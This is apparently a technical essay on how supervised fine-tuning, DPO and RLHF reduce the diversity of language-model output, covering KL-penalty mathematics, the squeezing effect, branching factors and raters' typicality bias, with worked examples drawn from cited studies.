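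Janus had noticed something similar in 2022. When the prompt imitated a Python programming session, text-davinci-002 produced fairly even random numbers, more even than davinci's. When janus put the same code inside a chat, the evenness largely disappeared. Prompts that looked like questions or instructions were very likely to cause collapse. This suggests that a model can keep some variety after training, even if the usual format doesn't bring it out. But format can't be the whole explanation, because text-davinci-002 also kept giving a mock forum story the same ending, and such a story probably resembles few instruction examples.

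Karouzos and colleagues tested whether writing out the reasoning made Think's answers alike. They gave the model an empty reasoning section, so that it had to answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Their own results for summaries contradict this. On summaries of Reddit posts, removing the reasoning raised the mean distance from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. But the summaries also became much worse. The judge had preferred Think's news summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time, and without the reasoning this fell to 50%. Much of the recovered variety may therefore have come from bad summaries. Their conclusion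 holds up better for stories, where the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245, compared with 0.540 for the base model, and quality barely changed.

### Planted metaphors

Fortier and colleagues argue that the base model already tends towards certain answers, and that SFT only reveals or strengthens this tendency. If SFT causes much of the narrowing, another possible explanation is that its examples teach the model to give those answers.

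They first measured how similar a model's answers were after each training stage, using two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tulu 3. Each version answered each of the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers to the same request.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
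| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers had already converged strongly after SFT and that later stages added only a little. They left out base models because those need different prompts, so the table can't show how much SFT changed. For Tulu 3, the conclusion seems too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers with different ideas typically score 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity just because they respond to the same request. The Tulu models were at or barely above that level after SFT, and most of the measurable convergence came with DPO. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different answers, but it is another sign that the stage at which answers converge depends on the training recipe.

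In the more original part of the study, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the form "X is a Y", but none used the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or the images the researchers expected for those topics. The model still clearly favoured one image for most topics. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39 of 100 attempts.

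The researchers then added one metaphor for each topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image's average share rose from 39% to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, the image appeared in only 1 to 12% of answers. The last set of metaphors compared each topic to food, including "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon". The model adopted none of the food images and mostly kept using the images that were already common.

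Fortier and colleagues describe this as amplifying convergence but not introducing it. But they also found that the model did pick up the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, still under 1% of the examples. Companies train on hundreds of thousands or millions of SFT examples, often written by only a few models, and a phrase that one of those models uses often could easily appear more than seven times. The planting experiment shows that a single odd example has little influence, but not that SFT can't give a model new habits.

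The food metaphors were also deliberately implausible. A good poet might use many images that are less predictable than a river but more plausible than a sandwich, and the most unusual of these are hard to sample from a model often enough to rank. The experiment didn't address whether a few apt but rare metaphors would make a model more original.

### Base models that answer like chatbots

In the third part of the study, Fortier and colleagues tried to make base models converge without further training. They first asked the models to continue the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The continuations were fairly varied. Llama's metaphors for nostalgia included "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother" and "a form of schizophrenia".

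Then they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same opening. This made the answers much more alike, and 87% of Llama's time metaphors now used a river. The table compares the most common answers from three base models under this prompt with those from the Llama model after the small round of SFT.

| Topic | Llama 3.1, base | Llama 3.1, after SFT | Olmo 3, base | Qwen3, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
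| Time | river (87%) | river | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | photograph | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | map | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | compass | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

Four cheerful words caused much of the narrowing that post-training causes. A base model can therefore produce very uniform answers, so a chatbot's uniformity doesn't have to come from its raters' preferences.

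The favourites themselves match less well. On three of the five topics, Llama's favourite image differed between the prompted base model and the SFT version. If SFT merely revealed a fixed preference, we would expect the same image both times. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several sets of associations and that the prompt or the training data determines which one appears. This seems right, but it is weaker than the claim that the base model already contained the convergence.

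The examples in a prompt had a large effect too. When the researchers showed Llama three common metaphors first, 82% of its time metaphors were rivers and 17% were thieves. After three less conventional metaphors, only 27% were rivers and 2% were thieves, and the rest were spread over 26 other images. A base model seems to imitate the style of whatever text it is given, whether clichéd or fresh.

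Another possible explanation for the effect of "Sure! Happy to help." is that it makes the base model imitate ChatGPT. All three base models are newer than ChatGPT, and the web was already full of chatbot answers when their developers collected the training text. Olmo 3's developers also mixed instructions into the last part of its pretraining. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge and think it may have been trained on more chatbot-like text. If this explanation is right, the convergence is already in the base model but originally came from other companies' post-training. Repeating the test on a base model from before ChatGPT, such as the original GPT-3, would help separate these explanations.

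### Random numbers and crystals

Samanta, Holtzman and West give a similar account in their study of random choices, a task where every possible answer can be counted. They compare post-training to crystallization, in which a small seed crystal can make atoms moving in many directions in a liquid all line up. A base model has many different distributions over numbers, depending on how it is asked, and SFT makes them all resemble one of these, which Samanta and colleagues call the seed.

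They tested OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or choosing a prime number below 50, with the same 100 lead-ins for each. For each task, they picked as the seed whichever of the base model's 100 distributions was closest on average to the distributions after SFT. They then calculated a ratio:

r = (largest distance from the seed to any distribution after SFT) / (largest distance from the seed to any base distribution)

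The distance is the average squared difference between the probabilities of each number. For example, if every distribution after SFT lies within 0.001 of the seed and the farthest base distribution is 0.01 away, the ratio r is 0.1. The ratio dropped sharply at SFT in both models. DPO and reinforcement learning then moved more probability onto the numbers already common in the seed. Those numbers' share of the probability ended up about 43% higher than in the base model for OLMo 2 and 28% higher for Tulu 3.

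The low ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. After SFT, the lead-in hardly matters, so the 100 distributions lie close together. The researchers searched 100 very different base distributions for the one nearest to that cluster. With so many candidates, one would probably be fairly close even if SFT didn't select anything. A seed from OLMo 2's base model also predicted Tulu 3's behaviour after SFT, which suggests that models share some habits, but the researchers also chose that seed by looking at the result. A stronger test would identify the seed before SFT, which Samanta and colleagues propose as future work.

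The idea could explain why other researchers have found no link between the favourite answers of base and aligned models. Janus thought text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers looked unrelated to davinci's, and Ansari found that a base model's top choice did not predict its aligned version's. Both used only a few prompts, and the relevant base distribution might appear only with a different prompt. But this makes the idea hard to refute, because one can always say nobody has found the right prompt yet.

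When models chose a number from 1 to 500, later training did not concentrate probability on the seed's common numbers as expected. The 100 lead-ins produced no seed for two more open-ended tasks, naming a random colour and giving a one-word metaphor for time. For those tasks, the researchers used the average distribution after SFT instead, which can show that later stages narrowed the output further but not that the base model already contained the pattern. The evidence for seeds is therefore strongest for small sets of numbers and weakest for tasks resembling creative writing.

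### Does post-training only reveal what was there?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence begins in pretraining. *Generative monoculture in large language models*, which studied book reviews and code, instead suggests that the root causes probably lie in alignment. In that study, changing the prompts or the sampling settings did not restore enough variety.

Some of this disagreement comes from confusing where a model's most common answer comes from with why the model gives it nearly every time. Pretraining is a good explanation for where it comes from, since a model that had never read of time as a river would be unlikely to settle on that image. (A preliminary check by Fortier and colleagues found, however, that counts in the pretraining text alone don't predict which images become most common.) But the base model used many other images unless the prompt pushed it towards the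 common ones, while after post-training an ordinary request is enough to get the river. The person asking therefore sees less variety, even if post-training added no new images.

A base model can write in many voices, including an assistant's. If later training limits it to the assistant's voice, that training has narrowed its output, even though the base model could already produce that voice.

The evidence for a purely latent cause is also narrow. The planting experiments used one base model with 8 billion parameters, about a thousand training examples and five topics, all abstract nouns with well-worn metaphors. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say they did not test changes to the whole SFT dataset. This weakens their suggestion that more diverse SFT data might not help much. They changed only a handful of examples at a time, while the Olmo 3 results and Schaffelder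 and Gatt's experiment both suggest that changing where most of the examples come from does make a difference.

The most likely account combines the two views. The base model can produce many different answers but is much more likely to give some than others. SFT then trains it to respond to almost every request in one style, and answers that fit that style become dominant. DPO often narrows the range further, especially when SFT has left a lot of variety. This can happen even if raters don't dislike originality and safety training doesn't suppress it, although such a dislike or suppression could make the narrowing worse.

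## How the training objective removes entropy

Preference tuning can narrow a model's output even if raters like originality and the training works exactly as intended. In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer a score, and training looks for the probabilities that maximize the average score minus a penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here y is a possible answer to a prompt, and π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. R(y) is the answer's reward, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, usually the model after SFT. The second sum is the KL penalty. It is zero if no probability has changed, and it grows as the model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the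 penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, preserves variety, and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers.

### The ideal solution

Without the KL penalty, the best strategy is to give only the answer with the highest reward, however small its lead. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this would happen even with a perfect reward model and unlimited exploration.

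With the penalty, the best possible probabilities are:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL distance between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the model in training, and the distance is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the reference model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence.

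Suppose a model can write only two poems and is equally likely to write either. The reward model scores one poem 1.0 and the other 0.9, and β is 0.05. The ratio of their new probabilities is exp(0.1/0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.4, so the first poem now has a probability of 88% and the second 12%. The table shows the result for other values of β.

| β | Poem with reward 1.0 | Poem with reward 0.9 | Effective number of poems |
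|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 12% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 1.0 |

If both poems had the same reward, each would stay at 50% whatever the value of β, so the ideal solution doesn't narrow the choice between true ties. But exact ties are rare because a reward model gives poems scores with many decimal places. A gap of 0.1 may reflect only length or the quirks of a few raters, and the formula magnifies it as much as it would a real difference. In two projects cited by Korbak and colleagues, raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time.

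Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A value of β therefore means little unless we know the scale of the rewards.

### Why common settings produce a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that optimizing the objective correctly often reduces diversity. They describe 0.001 as a common setting for β, the weight on the KL penalty. At that setting, if two answers are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the better one exp(100) times as likely as the other, or more than 10⁴³ times.

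*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, since every answer the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. The two papers differ only in their definition of collapse. An answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ is possible in theory, but no user will ever see it.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that, for models flexible enough to represent any set of probabilities, the KL penalty can lead to one peak or several, whichever direction it measures distance in. The outcome depends on β, the rewards and the reference model. This contradicts a common explanation, which attributes collapse to RLHF's use of the "reverse" KL. Researchers often call the reverse KL mode-seeking, while the "forward" KL, with the two models swapped, has a reputation for covering every possibility.

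Their second case is reinforcement learning in which every correct answer receives the same reward. The ideal solution then keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers the same as in the reference model. Suppose a model asked for a metaphor about time compares it to a river 45% of the time, to a loom 5% of the time, and gives no metaphor the other 50% of the time. If any metaphor receives a reward of 1 and a failure receives 0, training with a small β ends near 90% rivers and 10% looms. The user then gets a river about twice as often as before, even though rivers and looms receive the same reward.

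The penalty also makes unfamiliar answers harder to promote. A condition derived by GX-Chen and colleagues implies that an answer that starts out k times less likely than another needs β × ln k more reward to become equally likely. With β = 0.05, a poem that starts out a thousand times less likely than another needs about 0.35 more reward. A strong penalty therefore helps preserve both the reference model's variety and its clichés.

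GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equal-reward case by training Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned the full reward. Across a range of β values, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. That number was usually 1, which the starting model already preferred.

This is worse than the formula predicts. The ideal solution would keep the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, and it would never turn a preference for 1 into a preference for 2. The path that training takes must also matter. In the simplest setting, where each answer has its own adjustable score, a step that raises average reward changes an answer's score in proportion to

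π(y) × (R(y) − average reward)

Suppose the model answers 1 with probability 60% and 2 with probability 20%, and otherwise gives an invalid answer. If valid answers get a reward of 1 and invalid ones get 0, the average reward is 0.8, so each valid answer scores 0.2 above average. Training multiplies that margin by the answer's probability, which gives an upward adjustment of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for 1 but only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for 2. The more common answer therefore increases its lead while training is still removing the invalid ones. The penalty should later restore the balance, but training learns from the answers the model writes, so it can't easily bring back one that has stopped appearing. If the model happened to produce 2 more often early in training, that could explain the cases that ended on 2.

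*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure toward collapse and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Developers therefore have to tune the penalty carefully to avoid collapse.

In practice, the effect can be much smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat requests with a reward model and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, differences well within the margin of error. The answers became slightly more similar in meaning. The formula describes where training would end if it fully optimized its objective, and developers usually stop long before that.

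### When the majority takes everything

Variety can also matter because people disagree. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% another. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that maximizing reward without a penalty produces a model that gives only the first answer. The penalty reduces this effect, but it doesn't generally make the model's answers match the split among raters.

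RLHF usually assumes that the odds of raters preferring one answer to another equal exp(reward gap). Putting this into the solution gives a simple rule for two answers:

final odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, a 51–49 split among raters becomes a 60–40 split in the trained model's output at β = 0.1 and 98–2 at β = 0.01. Unequal starting odds cause a different error. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a suggestion of tea, but the reference model suggests coffee nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the trained model still suggests coffee 79% of the time, because the reference model favored it so heavily. At β = 0.1, it suggests tea 99.8% of the time, even though 30% of raters prefer coffee.

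Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preference. They show that the reference model can cause it even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, the penalty carries that imbalance into the trained model.

To see how common such imbalances are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually assigned one answer in a pair an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text grows.

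That makes the result less alarming than it sounds. A particular 200-word argument for tea is far less likely than the sentence "I would suggest coffee", but there are so many ways to write a long argument for tea that their combined probability could still be high. Comparing two exact texts can show that one wording of an opinion is rare, but not whether the opinion has disappeared from a model's answers.

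### How DPO pushes answers down

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF but reaches it without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express each answer's reward through its change in probability, which gives a loss that training can reduce directly:

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β ln[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)])

The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each training step raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and raises it by more when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

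The loss depends only on the difference between the preferred answer's term and the rejected answer's term. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss still falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this drop in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" and finds it worst when the two answers are similar. The probability that both answers lose shifts to other answers, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

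Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that when training pushes down a rejected answer, much of the probability it loses goes to whatever was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. The invented example below shows one step that only pushes down a rejected metaphor for time. In this simple setting, every other answer's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

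| Metaphor | Before | After rejecting "soup" |
|---|---|---|
| River | 60% | 71% |
| Thief | 25% | 21% |
| Loom | 10% | 7% |
| Soup | 5% | 1% |

The thief and the loom both became less common, even though nobody rejected them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proves that lowering a rejected answer's probability always raises that of the most likely remaining answer, and that this shift is stronger when the rejected answer was already rare. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), pushing a very unlikely answer down further teaches the model little about preferences but continues to shift probability in this way. The same shift happens in a basic statistical classifier, so it isn't specific to language models.

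The effect depends on which answers are rejected. If the same step had rejected the river, its share would have dropped from 60% to 45% and all three alternatives would have gained. DPO also makes preferred answers more likely, which can add variety if some of them were rare. So the mechanism is consistent with the drops in diversity that researchers have measured after DPO, but it doesn't make a drop inevitable.

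DPO's penalty can also be ineffective. If a dataset contains only one judgment on a pair of answers, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between their log-probabilities becomes. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports a warning by Azar and colleagues that DPO may therefore restrain the model too weakly and end with one fixed answer. In practice, developers limit this by stopping training early.

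### Training with no penalty, or with no reward

Some developers now leave out the KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues note that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage has none. In theory, training should then remove every answer that gets less than the maximum reward. If several answers tie for the maximum, a model that always gives the same one scores as well as a model that varies among them, so the objective does nothing to protect variety.

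Dropping the penalty doesn't always cause immediate collapse. RL-Zero, which had no penalty either, kept nearly all of the base model's diversity. But on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the final stage of Olmo 3 Instruct removed diversity equal to 37% of the base model's, the largest loss at any single stage apart from SFT. Mathematics was among the rewarded tasks, so training could change how the model solved these problems, and most of them have one obvious method for it to converge on.

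SFT can lower entropy without using a reward. It minimizes the average of −ln π(y) over the example answers, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the examples. If 90 of 100 example metaphors for time use a river, the ideal SFT model uses a river 90% of the time, even if the base model did so only 40% of the time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of training as mode-covering, because it spreads probability over everything in its target. But the target is the example set, so nothing in the SFT objective preserves variety that the examples leave out.

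Olmo 3 Think, which learned mostly from two other models' answers, fits this account. Its diversity fell most on contested questions from the PRISM dataset (78%) and on TruthfulQA (79%). Karouzos and colleagues argue that two models can't represent the range of views that such questions call for.

### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the fall in entropy token by token. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens, averaged over an answer:

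B = exp(H / N)

The branching factor is exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole answer, calculated with natural logarithms, and N is the answer's length in tokens. It is 2 if there are always two equally likely next tokens, and 1 if there is only ever one possible next token. Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1, ignoring the least likely tokens at each step.

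In the most extreme cases, the branching factor fell from about 12 in a base model to about 1.2 in its aligned version. If those values held for the first five tokens, the base model would have roughly 249,000 equally likely openings and the aligned model about 2.5. The tenfold drop in branching factor occurs only at the start of answers, and the reduction over whole answers was usually twofold to fivefold.

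The gap between base and aligned models closes partly because base models also become more predictable as they write. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both kinds of model. The text already written limits what is likely to come next, and alignment adds to this effect by making the model far more certain from the first words.

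On a story-writing task, the branching factor of one publicly released series of models fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT. Further training with either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, reduced it to 2.17, so about nine-tenths of the total drop came before preference training. In OLMo 2, an earlier family than Olmo 3, SFT caused the larger drop in the 7B model (42%, against 21% for DPO), but DPO caused the larger drop in the 13B model (26%, against 15% for SFT). The mathematics of reward maximization explains how preference tuning can narrow a model, but it can't explain the loss during SFT.

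### Why entropy is not originality

The branching factor counts choices between tokens, and many of those choices have nothing to do with ideas. The entropy of a model's texts has two parts:

H(text) = H(idea) + H(wording, given the idea)

If a model always compares time to a river but has 16 equally likely ways to word the comparison, its entropy is 4 bits, all from wording. A second model that chooses evenly among four images, with two equally likely wordings for each, has 3 bits. The first model has more entropy but only one image. Olmo 3 Think is closer to the first model, because its stories vary in wording but are alike in meaning.

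Averaging over tokens can also understate how varied a model's stories are. Suppose the first token of a 500-token story selects one of 16 equally likely plots, and that choice determines the other 499 tokens. The branching factor is 16^(1/500), or about 1.006, which is close to the minimum of 1 even though the model can write 16 different stories. A low branching factor shows that few positions have more than one likely token, but not how much the choices at those positions matter.

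Some of the lost entropy was worthless because it came from errors, as the comparison of correct answers showed, and more entropy can mean worse text. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a direct reward for entropy, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity, like the branching factor, is roughly the number of tokens a model chooses among.) They attribute this to meaningless text, which vastly outnumbers meaningful text and which the reward model had not learned to give low scores. The effect was much smaller in Llama-2-7B, which had a perplexity of 7.15, compared with 5.48 under ordinary RLHF.

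The objective doesn't measure originality. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a fresh poem or a clichéd one, and the reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. Training at β = 0.05 cuts the entropy of the choice from 1 bit to 0.53, and the user gets the fresh poem 88% of the time. If the scores are swapped, entropy falls by the same amount, but the user gets the cliché 88% of the time. In practice, the reference model already favours familiar answers, and whether preference tuning strengthens that tendency depends on what the raters reward.

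## How raters' taste for the familiar enters the model

A reward model usually has only raters' choices between pairs of answers to learn from, so it has to find scores, r, that would account for those choices. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain that training does this by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means reducing this loss over all the pairs:

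loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. If 60 of 100 raters pick the first of two jokes, the loss is lowest when its score is about 0.41 (ln(60/40)) higher than the other's.

This calculation doesn't include raters' reasons for their choices. If sixty raters choose the first joke, the gap is the same whether they found it funnier or just easier to take in, and the language model trains on that gap.

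### A tie-breaker that favours the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to pick the more familiar of two equally good answers. They call this typicality bias and base the idea on several findings in psychology. In the mere-exposure effect, people come to like things more simply by meeting them often. Research on processing fluency suggests that text which is easy to take in also seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues write the reward behind raters' choices as:

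r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality. π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for familiarity because the base model learned from a vast amount of existing text. The number α sets how much familiarity counts. (The full equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers.)

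The ideal solution of RLHF multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. With the new reward, that factor splits into exp(r_true(y)/β) and exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), and the latter equals π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the reference probability already in the solution gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

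The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. When several answers are equally good, the quality factor is the same for all of them, so training just raises each starting probability to the power γ. Suppose a model can produce three equally good jokes, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| γ | α, if β = 0.1 | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Effective number of jokes |
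|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 66% | 24% | 11% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 1.4 |

Without the bias, the three jokes would keep their starting proportions, because the ideal solution preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers. The bias makes the joke that was already most common dominate, even if the reward model has learned the raters' choices perfectly. The effect resembles lowering the temperature to 1/γ, but a user can't exactly undo it by raising the temperature, because temperature acts on one token at a time and γ acts on whole answers.

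A joke that starts out less likely can still catch up if it is better, but raters' bias increases the margin it needs. To become as common as an answer that starts out k times more likely, it must be better by (α + β) × ln k, compared with β × ln k if raters are unbiased. In the last row of the table, joke C would have to be better than joke A by 0.46 instead of 0.09.

One of the derivation's two important simplifications is that it uses the same π_ref for what raters find familiar and for the model that training starts from. RLHF usually starts from the model after SFT. If the base model still represents what raters find familiar, the solution is proportional to π_SFT(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β). The bias then favours responses that are likely under the base model, which aren't always the ones that are likely under the SFT model. In some cases this could even make the distribution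 more spread out.

The equation also assumes that a given increase in familiarity helps an answer by the same amount, however familiar the answer already is. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) cites the Wundt curve, an older idea from the psychology of art that pleasure rises with novelty up to a fairly high level and then falls. If readers of fiction respond this way, no single value of α would describe their taste, because α would be negative for hackneyed writing and positive for very strange writing.

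### What the preference data show

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of answers of equal quality. They used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, and formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each give or take 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted statistically for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

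The estimate of 0.57 is the weight on the average log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the weight on the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over tokens. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the weight per answer is a hundred times smaller, or 0.0057. At β = 0.1 this makes γ about 1.06, while using 0.57 without converting it would give 6.7.

Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter, because the probabilities of whole texts differ enormously. One standard deviation of typicality raised the reward by about 0.35. If two texts differ by that much, then at β = 0.1 the ideal solution to the training objective makes the more typical one exp(3.5), or about 33, times more likely relative to the other than it was before training. Developers rarely train that far, though, and much of the gap between two specific texts could be in their wording rather than their ideas.

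Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs of answers from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often a base model gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Across five base models, the rates ran from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship. They describe the rates as 4 to 12 points above 50%, but their chart includes smaller differences. The lowest rates were for human-labelled summaries of Reddit posts. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the 51.6% could be due to chance.

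These checks are also weaker evidence than HelpSteer because they don't match the answers on anything, so a preferred answer may be more probable just because it makes more sense. In one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers. The rates there were 57.5 to 60.2%, about as high as in the human data, so the pattern doesn't require a human rater who likes familiar phrases.

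### Familiar, or just clear?

A base model gives low probability to original phrasing, but also to clumsy sentences, odd word choices and abrupt changes of subject. Two answers can be equally correct while one is much easier to read, and a rater who marks the clearer one as more helpful is doing the job properly. Matching answers on correctness therefore doesn't rule out that raters are choosing for clarity rather than familiarity. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, participants found the AI-written text in a pair easier to read than the human one about 70% of the time, so people do notice readability, and machine prose tends to have it.

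Length may also confound the HelpSteer regression, which had no term for it. Language models become more predictable as they write, so longer answers often have a higher average probability per token, and raters may like longer answers for the detail.

Even if raters are rewarding clarity, the mathematics may not change. A reward that keeps rising with probability sharpens the model, whatever the reason for the rise. The effect on originality depends on whether raters still prefer the more probable answer when both answers are easy to read. If they do, training would still favor the most conventional of several well-written jokes; otherwise, it would remove the clumsy answers and leave the good ones in their old proportions. A test could distinguish these possibilities by using only pairs in which both answers are well written. It should use jokes or stories, because users usually want a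 predictable answer to a factual question.

The evidence on creative writing is thin. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi had people rate 100 human and 100 AI short stories on eleven qualities, then measured how predictable each story was to a base model. People rated the more predictable stories slightly higher. The strongest correlations with unpredictability were −0.23, for how effective a story was, and −0.21, for how elaborate it was. This could equally reflect a mild taste for the familiar or a taste for coherence. In West and Potts's poetry contest, raters' preferences were almost unrelated to originality, which looks more like indifference to it than dislike.

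### Narrowing that starts too early

Typicality bias works through preferences, so it can't directly explain a loss that happens before preference tuning. That is a serious limitation, since supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes before preference tuning, caused most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's stories.

Nik Khah and Bahreini provide a more specific test, because stories should become more predictable during DPO if preference data reward typical text. Measured with a base model from another family, the stories became more predictable only during SFT, then slightly less predictable during DPO. Zephyr's stories became no more predictable during DPO, even though its developers used UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in which the preferred answers were more typical.

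Stories written after DPO were, however, more familiar to each family's fully trained model, relative to its base model, than stories written after SFT. Preference tuning may therefore teach a model a house style that differs from typical text. But these are two small models, and UltraFeedback covers many kinds of requests besides stories.

Raters could still influence SFT indirectly, through examples that people rated highly, as with text-davinci-002, or through examples written by chatbots that had already been preference-tuned. In other cases, a model may simply pick up a cliché by imitation, whatever raters think of it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper reports that Liu found that SFT preserved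 diversity and DPO reduced it, the opposite of what Nik Khah and Bahreini found, so typicality bias could matter much more in some models than in others.

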